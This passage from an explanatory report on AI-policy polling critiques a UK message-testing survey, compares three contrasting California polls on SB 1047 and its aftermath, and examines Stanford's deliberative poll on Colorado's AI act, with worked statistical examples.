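The remarks also can't be used to test the figure, mainly because of how Stone chose the participants. A recruitment company screened them with the survey questions that best separated the mindsets. Four groups were for Alarmed Populists, Pragmatic Sceptics, Hopeful Regulators and the Uncertain Middle. The fifth was for women in marginal seats held by Labour, the governing party, who were thinking of abandoning it. In the survey, 88% of Alarmed Populists and 86% of Pragmatic Sceptics had said that the wealthiest would benefit most, so those groups were very unlikely to contradict the finding.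 There was no group for Market Optimists or Disengaged Traditionalists, who together make up 40% of the public and were much more often unsure.

Hearing a view in every group is also weak evidence of how common it is. If only one person in five held it, a random group of ten would still include at least one such person 89% of the time. The remarks illustrate the 68% figure and expand on it, but to test it, Stone would have needed to recruit people who had answered "working people" or "not sure" and ask them why.

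### Two statements with nothing in between

The 85% figure comes from a question that asked respondents to choose between two statements. The first was "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", adding that "voluntary guidelines aren't enough". The second was "We should trust companies to innovate responsibly", adding that "government shouldn't stand in the way with more rules". Respondents could also say they were unsure.

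This format, called forced choice, has a real advantage. Nobody can agree with both statements, so acquiescence can't inflate support for either. The disadvantage is that intermediate views disappear. A respondent might want:

- better enforcement of existing laws before Parliament passes new ones
- strict rules for AI in medicine and policing, but few elsewhere
- a legal duty to publish safety tests, and nothing more
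- voluntary guidelines for now, with laws if companies break them.

Most people with the first three views would probably choose "strong laws", because the only alternative is to trust the companies. The 85% is therefore good evidence that few people want to leave safety to companies, but much weaker evidence of how much law they want.

The question about health records has a similar gap, and in this case it could change the result. One statement allowed sharing with "trusted researchers and companies", while the other ruled out sharing with "private companies". A person who would share records with universities but not with companies had no suitable answer. If many people hold that view, the country may be less divided than it appears from the near-even split.

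Stone writes that the demand for regulation "is not an artefact of how you ask the question." He points to other surveys with different wording, including the Ada Lovelace Institute's 62%, 72% and 89%, and describes his 85% as the latest point in a rising trend, although it is lower than the institute's 89%. Agreement between differently worded surveys is good evidence that most people want more control over AI. But the institute's figures don't form a single trend with Stone's, because they measured what would make people comfortable and whether safety should come before speed.

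Offering a middle option can change a survey's headline result considerably. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's official statistics agency, asked a random sample of 3,510 adults whether AI has more risks, more benefits or equal amounts of both. 43% said equal, 38% said more risks and 13% said more benefits (ONS, 2026). Pessimists outnumbered optimists by about three to one, close to the ratio of concerned to excited people in Stone's survey, but they were not a majority. The ONS did not ask about regulation, so its survey doesn't show how far the 85% would fall with a middle option. Stone could have found out by offering a random half of his respondents a third statement.

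### How precise the figures are

Stone gives a margin of error of 2.7 points and an "effective analytical base" of 2,774 people. These don't fit together. A simple random sample of 2,774 would have a margin of 1.9 points. Turning the formula around gives the effective sample size that matches the published margin:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.027² ≈ 1,317

The figure of 2,774 is the number of respondents left after Stone gave no weight to people who withheld their ethnicity or education. The survey is about as precise as a random sample of 1,300, because he weighted down the extra respondents from minority groups and closely fought seats. The 2.7-point margin of error therefore seems correct, and the mistake is calling 2,774 the "effective" sample size.

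This hardly matters for the 85%, whose margin is about 2 points. It matters more for the health records question, where the seven-point lead has a margin of about 5 points. For the Uncertain Middle, the smallest mindset, the margin on a figure near 50% is about 8 points. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so all these margins are approximate.

### Brains, machines and journeys

Stone used the open-ended question to study metaphors. A coder identified figurative language with a standard procedure that involves asking whether a word has a more basic meaning than its meaning in the sentence. The coder then assigned each metaphor to one of 22 main types or 28 subtypes. Of the 2,911 answers, 2,758 were clear enough to code.

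The most common metaphors compared AI to a mind or body (23.8%) or to a machine (21.9%). Another 10.8% involved the supernatural or science fiction, such as "You're playing with fire. Terminator", and 8.2% treated AI as something fake. Only 2.3% described AI as a journey, compared with 25% in a separate collection of speeches, official documents and other elite writing. Stone concludes that a minister who talks of "charting a responsible course" is using language the public doesn't share.

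The comparison is weaker than it looks because respondents were explaining what AI is, which encourages comparisons with brains and machines, while politicians were mostly discussing what to do about it, which encourages talk of paths and next steps. Stone calls the comparison "directional" because the elite collection has only 465 coded metaphors, but a larger collection wouldn't remove the difference in topic. He could ask the public what the government should do about AI and see whether they use journey metaphors too.

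Stone also reads a lot into some ordinary phrases. He counts "a computer system which is fed data by humans" as an animal metaphor, and suggests that Pragmatic Sceptics, who used such phrases most, see a regulator as the handler of an animal that could bite. But "fed data" is a common computing phrase. Similarly, he says the public sees AI as a question of power first, although his example from the power category compares AI to "a digital assistant, or junior helper". He reports no measure of agreement between coders.

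### Rating messages moment by moment

In the dial test, the slider started at 50, the neutral point, and respondents had to move it at least once every two seconds. They heard the five messages in random order and gave each one an overall rating afterwards.

| Message | What it calls for | Rating afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must get creators' consent and pay them | 75.4 |
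| Independent regulator | The AI Security Institute gets legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Workers and unions get a say in automation | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Britain supports innovation, with clear rules for the most serious threats | 67.1 |

Unlike a single rating, the dial can show which sentence people react to. In the copyright message, the average rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "That's not progress, it's robbery". But the dial doesn't show why people move it. During the workers message, ratings from two mindsets fell below 50 as the speaker accused global corporations of replacing British workers. Stone interprets this as opposition to the corporations, not to the message. Yet when the long-term message scored poorly, he concluded that the argument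 had failed. Both interpretations may be correct, but the dial ratings alone can't confirm either.

Stone concludes that messages work best when they name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. Five messages are too few to establish this, because they also differ in subject and tone. The long-term message called on the government to act, listed bioweapons and terrorism among the dangers and proposed safeguards, yet it came fourth. The copyright message may have come first simply because people think artists deserve to be paid. To separate these explanations, he would need to play half the sample the copyright message with its attack on "US tech firms led by billionaires", and the other half the same message without the attack.

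He also writes that the innovation message "collapsed on reflection", but in his own figures its average score rose slightly between the dial test and the later rating, from about 65 to 67. It rose in four of the six mindsets and fell by about four points in the other two. It ended up last because the other messages rose by more.

The focus groups were most useful in correcting the workers message. It had scored well in the survey, but in two groups of mostly professional people, five of nine participants rejected its nostalgic opening about factories and docks. One said it was "written about us", not for us. An employment lawyer suggested naming call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead. The discussions gave Stone a reason to change a message despite its good score, which is integration in the full sense. He did not test the new version, so nobody knows whether it would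 keep the support of people who liked the original.

### Changing a few words

The randomised comparisons are the strongest part of the study, because chance alone decided who saw which wording. One third of respondents rated how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. Another third saw the question with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest saw it with "before China does". The share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 53% for the plain question, 63% for the version mentioning the United States and 55% for the one mentioning China. With about 440 effective respondents for each version, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than 6 or 7 points. So mentioning the United States probably did raise support, while mentioning China may have made no difference overall.

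Stone also compares voters of different parties. Among people who voted Green in 2024, mentioning China lowered the figure from 39% to 31%, and he warns that naming the wrong country to the wrong audience "backfires". But only about 55 Green voters saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points even before weighting, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

In other comparisons, the same people answered the policy questions twice, the second time after seeing information about how favourably people view AI companies. These comparisons are labelled "A/B testing", but that term usually means a randomised trial of two versions. Support for regulation rose by between 4 and 10 points, but Stone can't tell whether the information caused the rise, because there was no group that answered twice and saw nothing in between.

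### From findings to advice

Stone makes 39 recommendations to politicians, campaigners, funders and regulators, built around a three-part message. The "values" are that technology should work for ordinary people, the "villain" is a handful of American technology billionaires whom nobody is stopping, and the "vision" is strong, independent rules with real penalties.

Stone bases much of his advice on particular findings. Independent regulators were popular. The AI Security Institute, the government team that tests advanced models, had a slightly negative rating, and 54% of respondents had no opinion of it. Stone therefore advises politicians to promise an independent watchdog with legal powers. Because health records divide Labour's current and former voters, he suggests that the party discuss patient consent and limits on commercial use instead of taking a side. No focus-group participant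 could name a trusted public voice on AI, so he urges funders to support such voices.

The villain, billionaires and wealthy corporations, comes from another forced choice, in which 63.5% preferred to rein in their power and 27.1% preferred to support the businesses and engineers behind AI. Even voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, chose the first option by 55% to 34%. But neither statement mentioned a law or a regulator, so the result doesn't show that these voters would back any particular rule.

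Some of Stone's advice goes beyond the evidence. He suggests telling voters that "AI is why your insurance premium went up". The focus groups showed that people find this believable, not that it is true of any given voter's premium. The line also breaks his own rule that campaigners should never present AI itself as the one acting.

The findings lost further precision in Diffusion's short public summary, *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us*. It describes the 10% who expected working people to benefit most as the only ones who think AI's gains will "reach ordinary people". It also says that one in seven of Labour's 2024 voters would vote Labour again, but that is roughly Labour's share of all respondents. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web version of the full report, puts the figure for Labour's 2024 voters at about 44%.

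### The case for and against research designed to persuade

Stone is open about his aims. He labels passages of advice "Strategic Implication" and tells readers that these are judgements rather than findings. The labels help, but some interpretation appears outside them, such as his claim that the public has reached "a settled consensus". He also publishes his methods and the full text of all five messages, which made most of the criticisms above possible.

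The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the work, and Stone states that it had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions. There is no evidence that it interfered, but it could still have chosen a researcher whose conclusions it expected to like. Its website hosts the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report calling for guardrails on AI, and Stone is affiliated with a Cambridge research centre that bears the foundation's name, according to Tech Policy Press' *Daniel Stone*.

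There is a good case for this kind of research. Anyone who wants a law passed has to persuade people, and it is better to learn how they understand the subject than to guess. Companies and political parties already test messages, usually in private, whereas publishing the results lets opponents and journalists see the techniques. Campaigners also have reason to measure accurately, because a message that only seems to work in tests will fail when they use it.

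The main objection is that finding the best argument for one side doesn't show what people would want after hearing both. None of Stone's five messages opposed new rules, and even the innovation message included a call for some. A minister deciding on a bill would need to know how much support would remain once people heard about its costs. If campaigners use these messages successfully, later polls will also partly measure the effect of the campaign.

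A survey can have a purpose and still be accurate, and other studies have purposes too. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI, also found more worry than optimism, so that finding probably doesn't reflect either organisation's aims. Stone's claims about which villain a message should name have no such outside support.

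## California's Senate Bill 1047: three polls on one bill

In 2024, supporters and opponents of a California bill on AI safety both polled the state's voters about it, and each side's results supported its position. The head of a group that favoured the bill then wrote a third poll with one of its critics. All three polls used only closed questions, so none is a mixed-methods survey. They are useful because they covered the same bill within ten weeks of one another but produced very different figures.

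State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. In its final form, it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

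The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode and the nonprofit Economic Security California sponsored the bill. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The AI company Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener amended the bill, the company wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", The American Prospect reported.

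### The three polls side by side

The first poll, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), came from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by a pollster at the firm Bold Decision, reports the second. The memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect identified the California Chamber of Commerce as the organisation behind it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the third. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI.

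| | AI Policy Institute | Chamber of Commerce | Colson and Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 9 July | 9–12 August | 13–14 September |
| Online sample | 1,000 voters | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophic harm | Creates an agency; fines "small startup companies" | Requires safety protocols and audits; creates a board; lets the attorney general sue |
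| Case for it | Risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against it | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | Concentrated power, harm to open-source AI |
| Order of arguments | For, then against | Against only | Against, then for |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
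| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% "not sure" | 26% "neutral" | 13% |
| Net support | +39 | −18 | +37 |

Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, fell by 57 points between the first poll and the second, then rose by 55 points in the third.

### What respondents read

The Chamber's respondents read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that "some say" such rules would drive companies out of California. The question did not state the bill's purpose or mention safety tests or any harm that AI might cause.

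The July respondents read some of the same objections, including red tape and companies leaving the state, but they had first read about safety tests and biological weapons. The Chamber's result is therefore probably due more to the lack of any argument for the bill than to the arguments against it.

Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", while a Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that it came directly from language in the bill. The question's description of the size of the fines was defensible. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), a first violation could have cost up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the fines could have reached $10 million and then $30 million. But few people would call a company that can spend that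 much on one model a small startup. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points that opponents misrepresented.

The question before it probably lowered support too. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and 80% had said it was important for the state to lead the industry. (California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so this implied growth of up to about 60%.) An earlier question can change the answers to a later one, which is called an order effect. Someone who has just called California's lead in AI important may hesitate to support a bill that supposedly endangers it. In the other two polls, the question about the bill came first.

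The Chamber's "neutral" also differs from the institute's "not sure". A person who sees merit on both sides and a person who has never heard of the bill could both choose "neutral". Rosenblatt did offer "don't know / not sure" on the next question, about whether the federal government or the states should make AI policy, and 24% chose it.

The July question was also slanted. It described the bill as making developers liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to oppose, and it didn't mention the new state regulator. When the institute asked about that regulator separately, 53% supported it, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures. The question also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents seem less reasonable.

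### Why wording cannot take all the blame

Chance explains little of the swing. If s is the share in support, o the share opposed and n the effective sample size, the margin of error on net support is

margin = 1.96 × √((s + o − (s − o)²) ÷ n)

The institute's published margin of 5.2 points on a single percentage implies an effective sample of about 355 people, so its +39 has a margin of about 8 points. The Chamber's −18 has a margin of about 5 points, or somewhat more if Bold Decision weighted its results. The 57-point difference between the two results therefore has a margin of about 10 points.

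The polls also differed in dates, samples, answer options and earlier questions, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Dates probably mattered little. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* describes another survey, of 1,000 voters on 4 and 5 August, which ended four days before the Chamber's fieldwork began. It found 65% in favour and 25% against, or +40. Another of the institute's polls, in late August, found 70% in favour, according to The American Prospect. Limiting the sample to likely voters doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since the joint poll also sampled only likely voters and found +37.

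The Chamber's figure looks like an outlier compared with other polls. USC's *State poll* (2024), run with two other Californian universities, surveyed 1,685 likely voters in September and found 56.9% in favour and 14.7% against. The universities had no evident stake in the bill. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted in May for a sponsor of the bill, found 77% support, the opposite extreme from the Chamber's result. It told 800 likely voters about possible catastrophes and the proposed safeguards but gave no opposing argument.

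Support was 77% when respondents read only the case for the bill, between 59% and 70% when they read both sides in the institute's polls, and 28% when they read only the case against. Wording, including the earlier question about jobs, is the most plausible reason for most of that range. To measure its effect, a pollster would need to randomly assign the different versions within one sample, as Stone did with a question about British-made AI.

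### Liking the bill and wanting it passed

Respondents to the July survey were also asked whether their representatives in the state legislature should vote for the bill. 47% said yes, 15% said no, and 38% were not sure. The undecided share was up from 22% on the first question, even though respondents had since answered eight questions about individual provisions, none with an opposing argument, and had read both sides' arguments again.

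Among people who took a side, about three-quarters were in favour each time (59 out of 79, then 47 out of 62). But fewer people were willing to tell a legislator what to do than to say they liked the bill. Some may have wanted to leave the decision to their representatives, and others may have formed their first opinion on the spot and doubted it when the question became more practical. When asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill, 52% said yes and 34% were not sure.

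The answers also suggest that few voters would have punished a legislator for supporting the bill. While 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported it, 16% said they would be less likely to, and 47% said it would make no difference. The 47% who favoured a yes vote is a better measure of what voters wanted lawmakers to do than the 59% who supported the bill as described.

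### A question written with an opponent

Colson and Ball's poll is stronger evidence because each of them could object to unfair wording before anyone knew the results, which makes it hard for either side to blame the wording afterwards. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that opponents had dismissed earlier polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run them. The joint poll partly answered that criticism, although the institute still used its usual kind of opt-in web panel.

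Ball was also only one of the bill's critics. The joint poll's first question included his concern that the bill would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and so concentrate power in a few companies. The poll didn't test the Chamber's objections about fines and jobs leaving California. The July poll did mention companies leaving the state, and a majority still supported the bill, but neither of the institute's polls tested the objection about fines.

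Support was lower on the follow-up questions:

- 54% agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 28% with the opponents', after reading a longer set of objections.
- 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents when the question named prominent people and organisations on each side.
- 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

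These figures suggest that the 62% included many soft supporters, though they don't show people changing their minds, because the questions differ. Familiar names can also narrow the partisan gap. On the first question, support was 15 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. On the second, which named Musk as a supporter and Pelosi as an opponent, the gap was only 3 points. A poll that names nobody may therefore be a poor guide to opinion after a public campaign.

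Wording that two experts consider fair can still confuse the public. The joint question was almost 150 words long and included the bill's full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Some respondents may have taken in little of the question beyond the words "safe and secure".

### What interviews could have added

None of the pollsters reported asking people how they understood the question. Researchers can do this with cognitive interviews, in which a person answers a draft question and then explains what each part meant to them. One or two dozen interviews could reveal misunderstandings before a poll goes out to 1,000 people.

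An interviewer could have asked the Chamber's respondents which companies they thought would have to pay fines. If many pictured a five-person startup, they were opposing something the bill did not do. The 46% would deserve more weight if respondents understood that the bill covered only very expensive models and still disliked the new agency. An interviewer for the July poll could have asked what "catastrophic harm" brought to mind. A supporter who thought of mass unemployment would have misunderstood what Wiener's bill covered.

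The survey counted together all of the 38% who were not sure how legislators should vote, whatever their reasons. Someone who had never heard of the bill might have wanted more information, while someone torn between safety and jobs might have preferred a compromise. These would call for different responses from a legislator.

### How both sides used the polls

The AI Policy Institute openly wanted to influence lawmakers. In its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, Colson called the July results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation". The announcement included the 59% but left out the 47% who wanted legislators to vote for the bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the same poll on 23 July.

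In August the institute used its next poll to oppose Anthropic's proposed amendments. It reported that 56% of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office for overseeing AI developers, and 16% wanted to remove it. Keeping the division was one of the most specific recommendations from any of the polls, but Wiener, the bill's author, removed it on 15 August in a set of changes that followed advice from industry. As a result, the Chamber's description of a new state agency was less accurate when the Chamber promoted its poll in late August, although the final bill did include a board.

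According to The American Prospect, the Chamber got its figures into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, without at first publishing the full results. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day.

Supporters then turned to Governor Newsom. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign the bill, though most of them lived outside California. The sponsors also listed "77% of California voters" as part of the bill's coalition, as quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. That figure came from the one-sided poll in May, whose respondents had only answered a pollster's questions and had not joined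 a coalition by doing so.

Companies with a position on AI laws still commission such polls. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that a July 2026 poll sponsored by Anthropic found 75% support for a Massachusetts bill requiring major AI developers to create safety frameworks. Lawmakers were due to debate the bill days later.

### The veto and the law that followed

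Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention any poll. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller models could prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using AI in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

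Many readers doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought it more likely that he feared for the industry, gave in to lobbying or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, blames donors and political allies. These explanations are plausible but largely speculative, and they come from people who wanted the bill to pass.

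Ball, who opposed the bill, also found the message confusing. But in the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he said Newsom had a point about size. OpenAI's new o1 models led on benchmarks but appeared to fall below the bill's threshold. Ball suggested that lawmakers could take up some of the better ideas separately, such as transparency about safety plans and protection for whistleblowers.

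The next law, SB 53, went in roughly that direction. After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener "the green light" to put its findings into a new bill. SB 53 adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

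SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). It does not require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. BillTrack50 gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, far below what SB 1047 could have imposed. Anthropic supported the new bill, while the Chamber would have opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California Assembly analysis. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI.

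No direct evidence links the polls to the veto or to SB 53, the 2025 law. The veto went against every poll described here except the Chamber's, but that doesn't mean the Chamber's poll persuaded Newsom, whose stated reasons hardly resemble its question. SB 53 is consistent with the public support found in the other polls, but it is also consistent with the experts' report, and accounts of the law's origins credit the report. Carnegie California's survey of 1,601 Californians (2025) came too late to shape that report, because fieldwork began on 27 June 2025, after the experts had finished. The earlier polls may have helped convince Newsom that he could not simply drop the subject, but showing this would require testimony or records from his office.

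## The deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

In autumn 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI act, surveying people before and after they learned about the law and discussed it. Participants had about two and a half hours of discussion and could question experts, whereas respondents to the California polls were given at most a long paragraph explaining SB 1047.

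### What the law asked of companies

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The New Mexico Legislature's briefing for lawmakers, *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, SB24-205*, describes it as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one (Rice, 2024, *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*). Consequential decisions are those about a person's access to things like jobs, housing, health care, education and loans.

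The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) separates developers, who build such systems, from deployers, who use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of AI.

Suppose a hospital in Denver buys software that scores job applicants and rejects those with low scores. The software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to give the hospital documents on the software's training data, known limits and testing. The hospital would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact every year and tell applicants about the software. A rejected applicant could have asked for the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed. If the company discovered that its software had probably discriminated,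 it would have had 90 days to tell its customers and the state's attorney general.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the applicant could not have sued under it. According to the New Mexico Legislature, the law would also have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had fulfilled its other duties, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

### What ordinary polls leave open

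People may support some of these duties and not others. Someone might want employers to tell applicants about the software but think a yearly assessment is too much for a small firm. Most polls are too general to show this. Flaherty's (2026) *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey* reports that 66% of the 1,389 Colorado voters surveyed by Magellan Strategies had an unfavourable view of AI and 77% expected it to eliminate jobs. These figures are compatible with support for almost any law. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* is closer to the subject of the act, reporting that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

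A national poll by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, found that 75% supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, and 66% supported testing for racial and gender bias before use. But proof is a much stricter standard than the reasonable care that Colorado required, and few people answering a short poll will have considered how a company could prove this or what it would cost. In a deliberative poll, participants can learn the difference before saying which standard they prefer.

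### How the exercise worked

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). He wanted to estimate what the public would think if people had balanced information and time to hear others. Participants in the early polls met in person, often for a weekend, but the Colorado poll took place on Stanford's own video platform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform in detail.

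Organisers of a deliberative poll first recruit a sample as close to random as they can. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's short summary of the exercise, reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. The lab does not explain in the summary how it recruited any of them, and the recruitment method strongly affects how far the results apply to everyone else.

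Everyone, including the control group, then answers a first questionnaire. Afterward, only the participants receive a briefing with background facts and arguments for and against each proposal. The public dispute over Colorado's disclosure rules suggests what a briefing should include. Supporters in the Public Interest Coalition argued that companies have strong reasons to hide their use of these systems, partly because customers and workers dislike them. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, technology companies objected that the act's very detailed disclosures and some of its other provisions would force developers to leave the state.

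Next, the participants join small video groups. The topics in this poll were AI in the workplace, in health care and in housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. Software runs each group without a human moderator. It displays the arguments from the briefing, keeps a queue of speakers and cuts off long turns. The limit is 45 seconds, according to democracy.community. Participants can vote to move on to the next proposal. The software doesn't correct false statements, and nobody asks the group to reach agreement.

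Each group also drafts and ranks questions, and a panel of experts answers some of them in front of all the participants. Finally, the participants and the control group answer the questionnaire again.

Gelauff and colleagues list two sessions for this exercise in their table of past events, with 364 hours of attendance over 40 hours of room time, so about nine people were in a room at any moment. If they shared the two and a half hours equally, each had about 16 minutes to speak, minus the time spent on introductions and drafting questions. This is far more time than an ordinary poll allows, but it isn't much for a law with this many parts.

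The platform normally sends private prompts to people who have said little, but a fault kept these prompts from appearing between February 2025 and February 2026. The Colorado exercise took place during that period, so quiet participants had less encouragement to speak than the method is supposed to provide.

Gelauff and colleagues date the exercise to September 2025, not October, and count 186 people assigned to rooms, which is fewer than the 202 national participants alone in the lab's results. The room count should be the higher of the two, because it includes people who never finished the second questionnaire. It is higher for the lab's November 2025 exercise on AI agents, which had 535 people assigned to rooms and 503 participants reported by Stanford CDDRL, the lab's parent centre. The table that Gelauff and colleagues give may cover only some of the Colorado sessions, but neither source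 explains the difference.

### Subtracting the control group's change

Participants may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the event. A scandal about hiring software might be in the news that month, or the first questionnaire might make people think about the subject. The control group experiences the same news and answers the same questions, so its change is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the participants' change gives the difference in differences:

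effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

The lab's summary gives no before-and-after figures for individual proposals, so the percentages below are invented. The group sizes are those of the national exercise. The example proposal is that anyone rejected by hiring software should be able to appeal to a human.

| | Support before | Support after | Change |
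|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (202) | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Control group (273) | 62% | 65% | +3 points |

The difference in differences is 12 − 3, or 9 points. Based on the participants' figures alone, the event's effect would appear to be 12 points. Stone's before-and-after comparisons in Britain have the same weakness because they had no control group.

The margin of error depends on how many people changed their answers, including those whose changes cancelled out. If g is the share of a group that moved into support, l the share that moved out of it, and n the size of the group, then

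margin = 1.96 × √(sum over both groups of (g + l − (g − l)²) ÷ n)

Suppose 20% of the participants moved into support and 8% moved out, compared with 10% and 7% of the control group. The estimated effect is then 9 points, with a margin of error of 8.6 points, so the true effect could be from almost zero to nearly 18 points. For the Colorado groups of 52 and 67, the same changes would give a margin of about 17 points. The lab could therefore say little about how discussion affected the people who live under the law unless the effect was very large.

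Even these margins are too narrow, because people in the same room hear the same speakers and their answers may change in similar ways. If room membership explained 5% of the variation in how people's answers changed, with nine people to a room, the participants' contribution to the variance would grow by a factor of 1.4. The national margin would rise to 9.7 points, and the 9-point effect would no longer be clearly different from zero. A long questionnaire also increases the risk of false positives, since if the lab tested 40 proposals and discussion affected none of them, about two would still appear to show an effect by chance.

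A control group also helps only if the two groups would have changed equally without the event. Random assignment is the best way to ensure this. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three earlier events on the same platform, describes random assignment to treatment or control, but one of the events had no control group. If a control group consists of people who declined to attend, they may follow the news less closely than participants and change their minds for different reasons. Some researchers avoid this problem by having two groups, both made up of people who agreed to attend, deliberate on different subjects, so that each serves as the control group for the other.

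Even a well-measured effect would be the effect of the whole event, so it could not show whether people changed their minds because of the briefing, the experts or one another. To isolate the briefing's effect, the lab could give a third group the briefing alone.

### What the discussions can add

The platform for a deliberative poll records and transcribes every contribution, so researchers can compare what each participant said with how that person's answers changed. In its report on an earlier exercise about generative AI, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) included a qualitative section that began to explain why some participants had changed their opinions. The lab also found that AI users and non-users generally moved towards each other. For example, non-users had initially been much less willing than users to accept chatbots that might offend people.

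The summary of the Colorado exercise includes no quotations or themes, so it doesn't show which arguments persuaded people. Knowing those arguments would be especially useful for a law with so many parts. For example, two participants might both turn against yearly impact assessments, one because small employers could not afford them and the other because companies would be assessing themselves. Exempting small employers would satisfy the first person, while the second would probably want outside audits.

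### Objections and the organisers' replies

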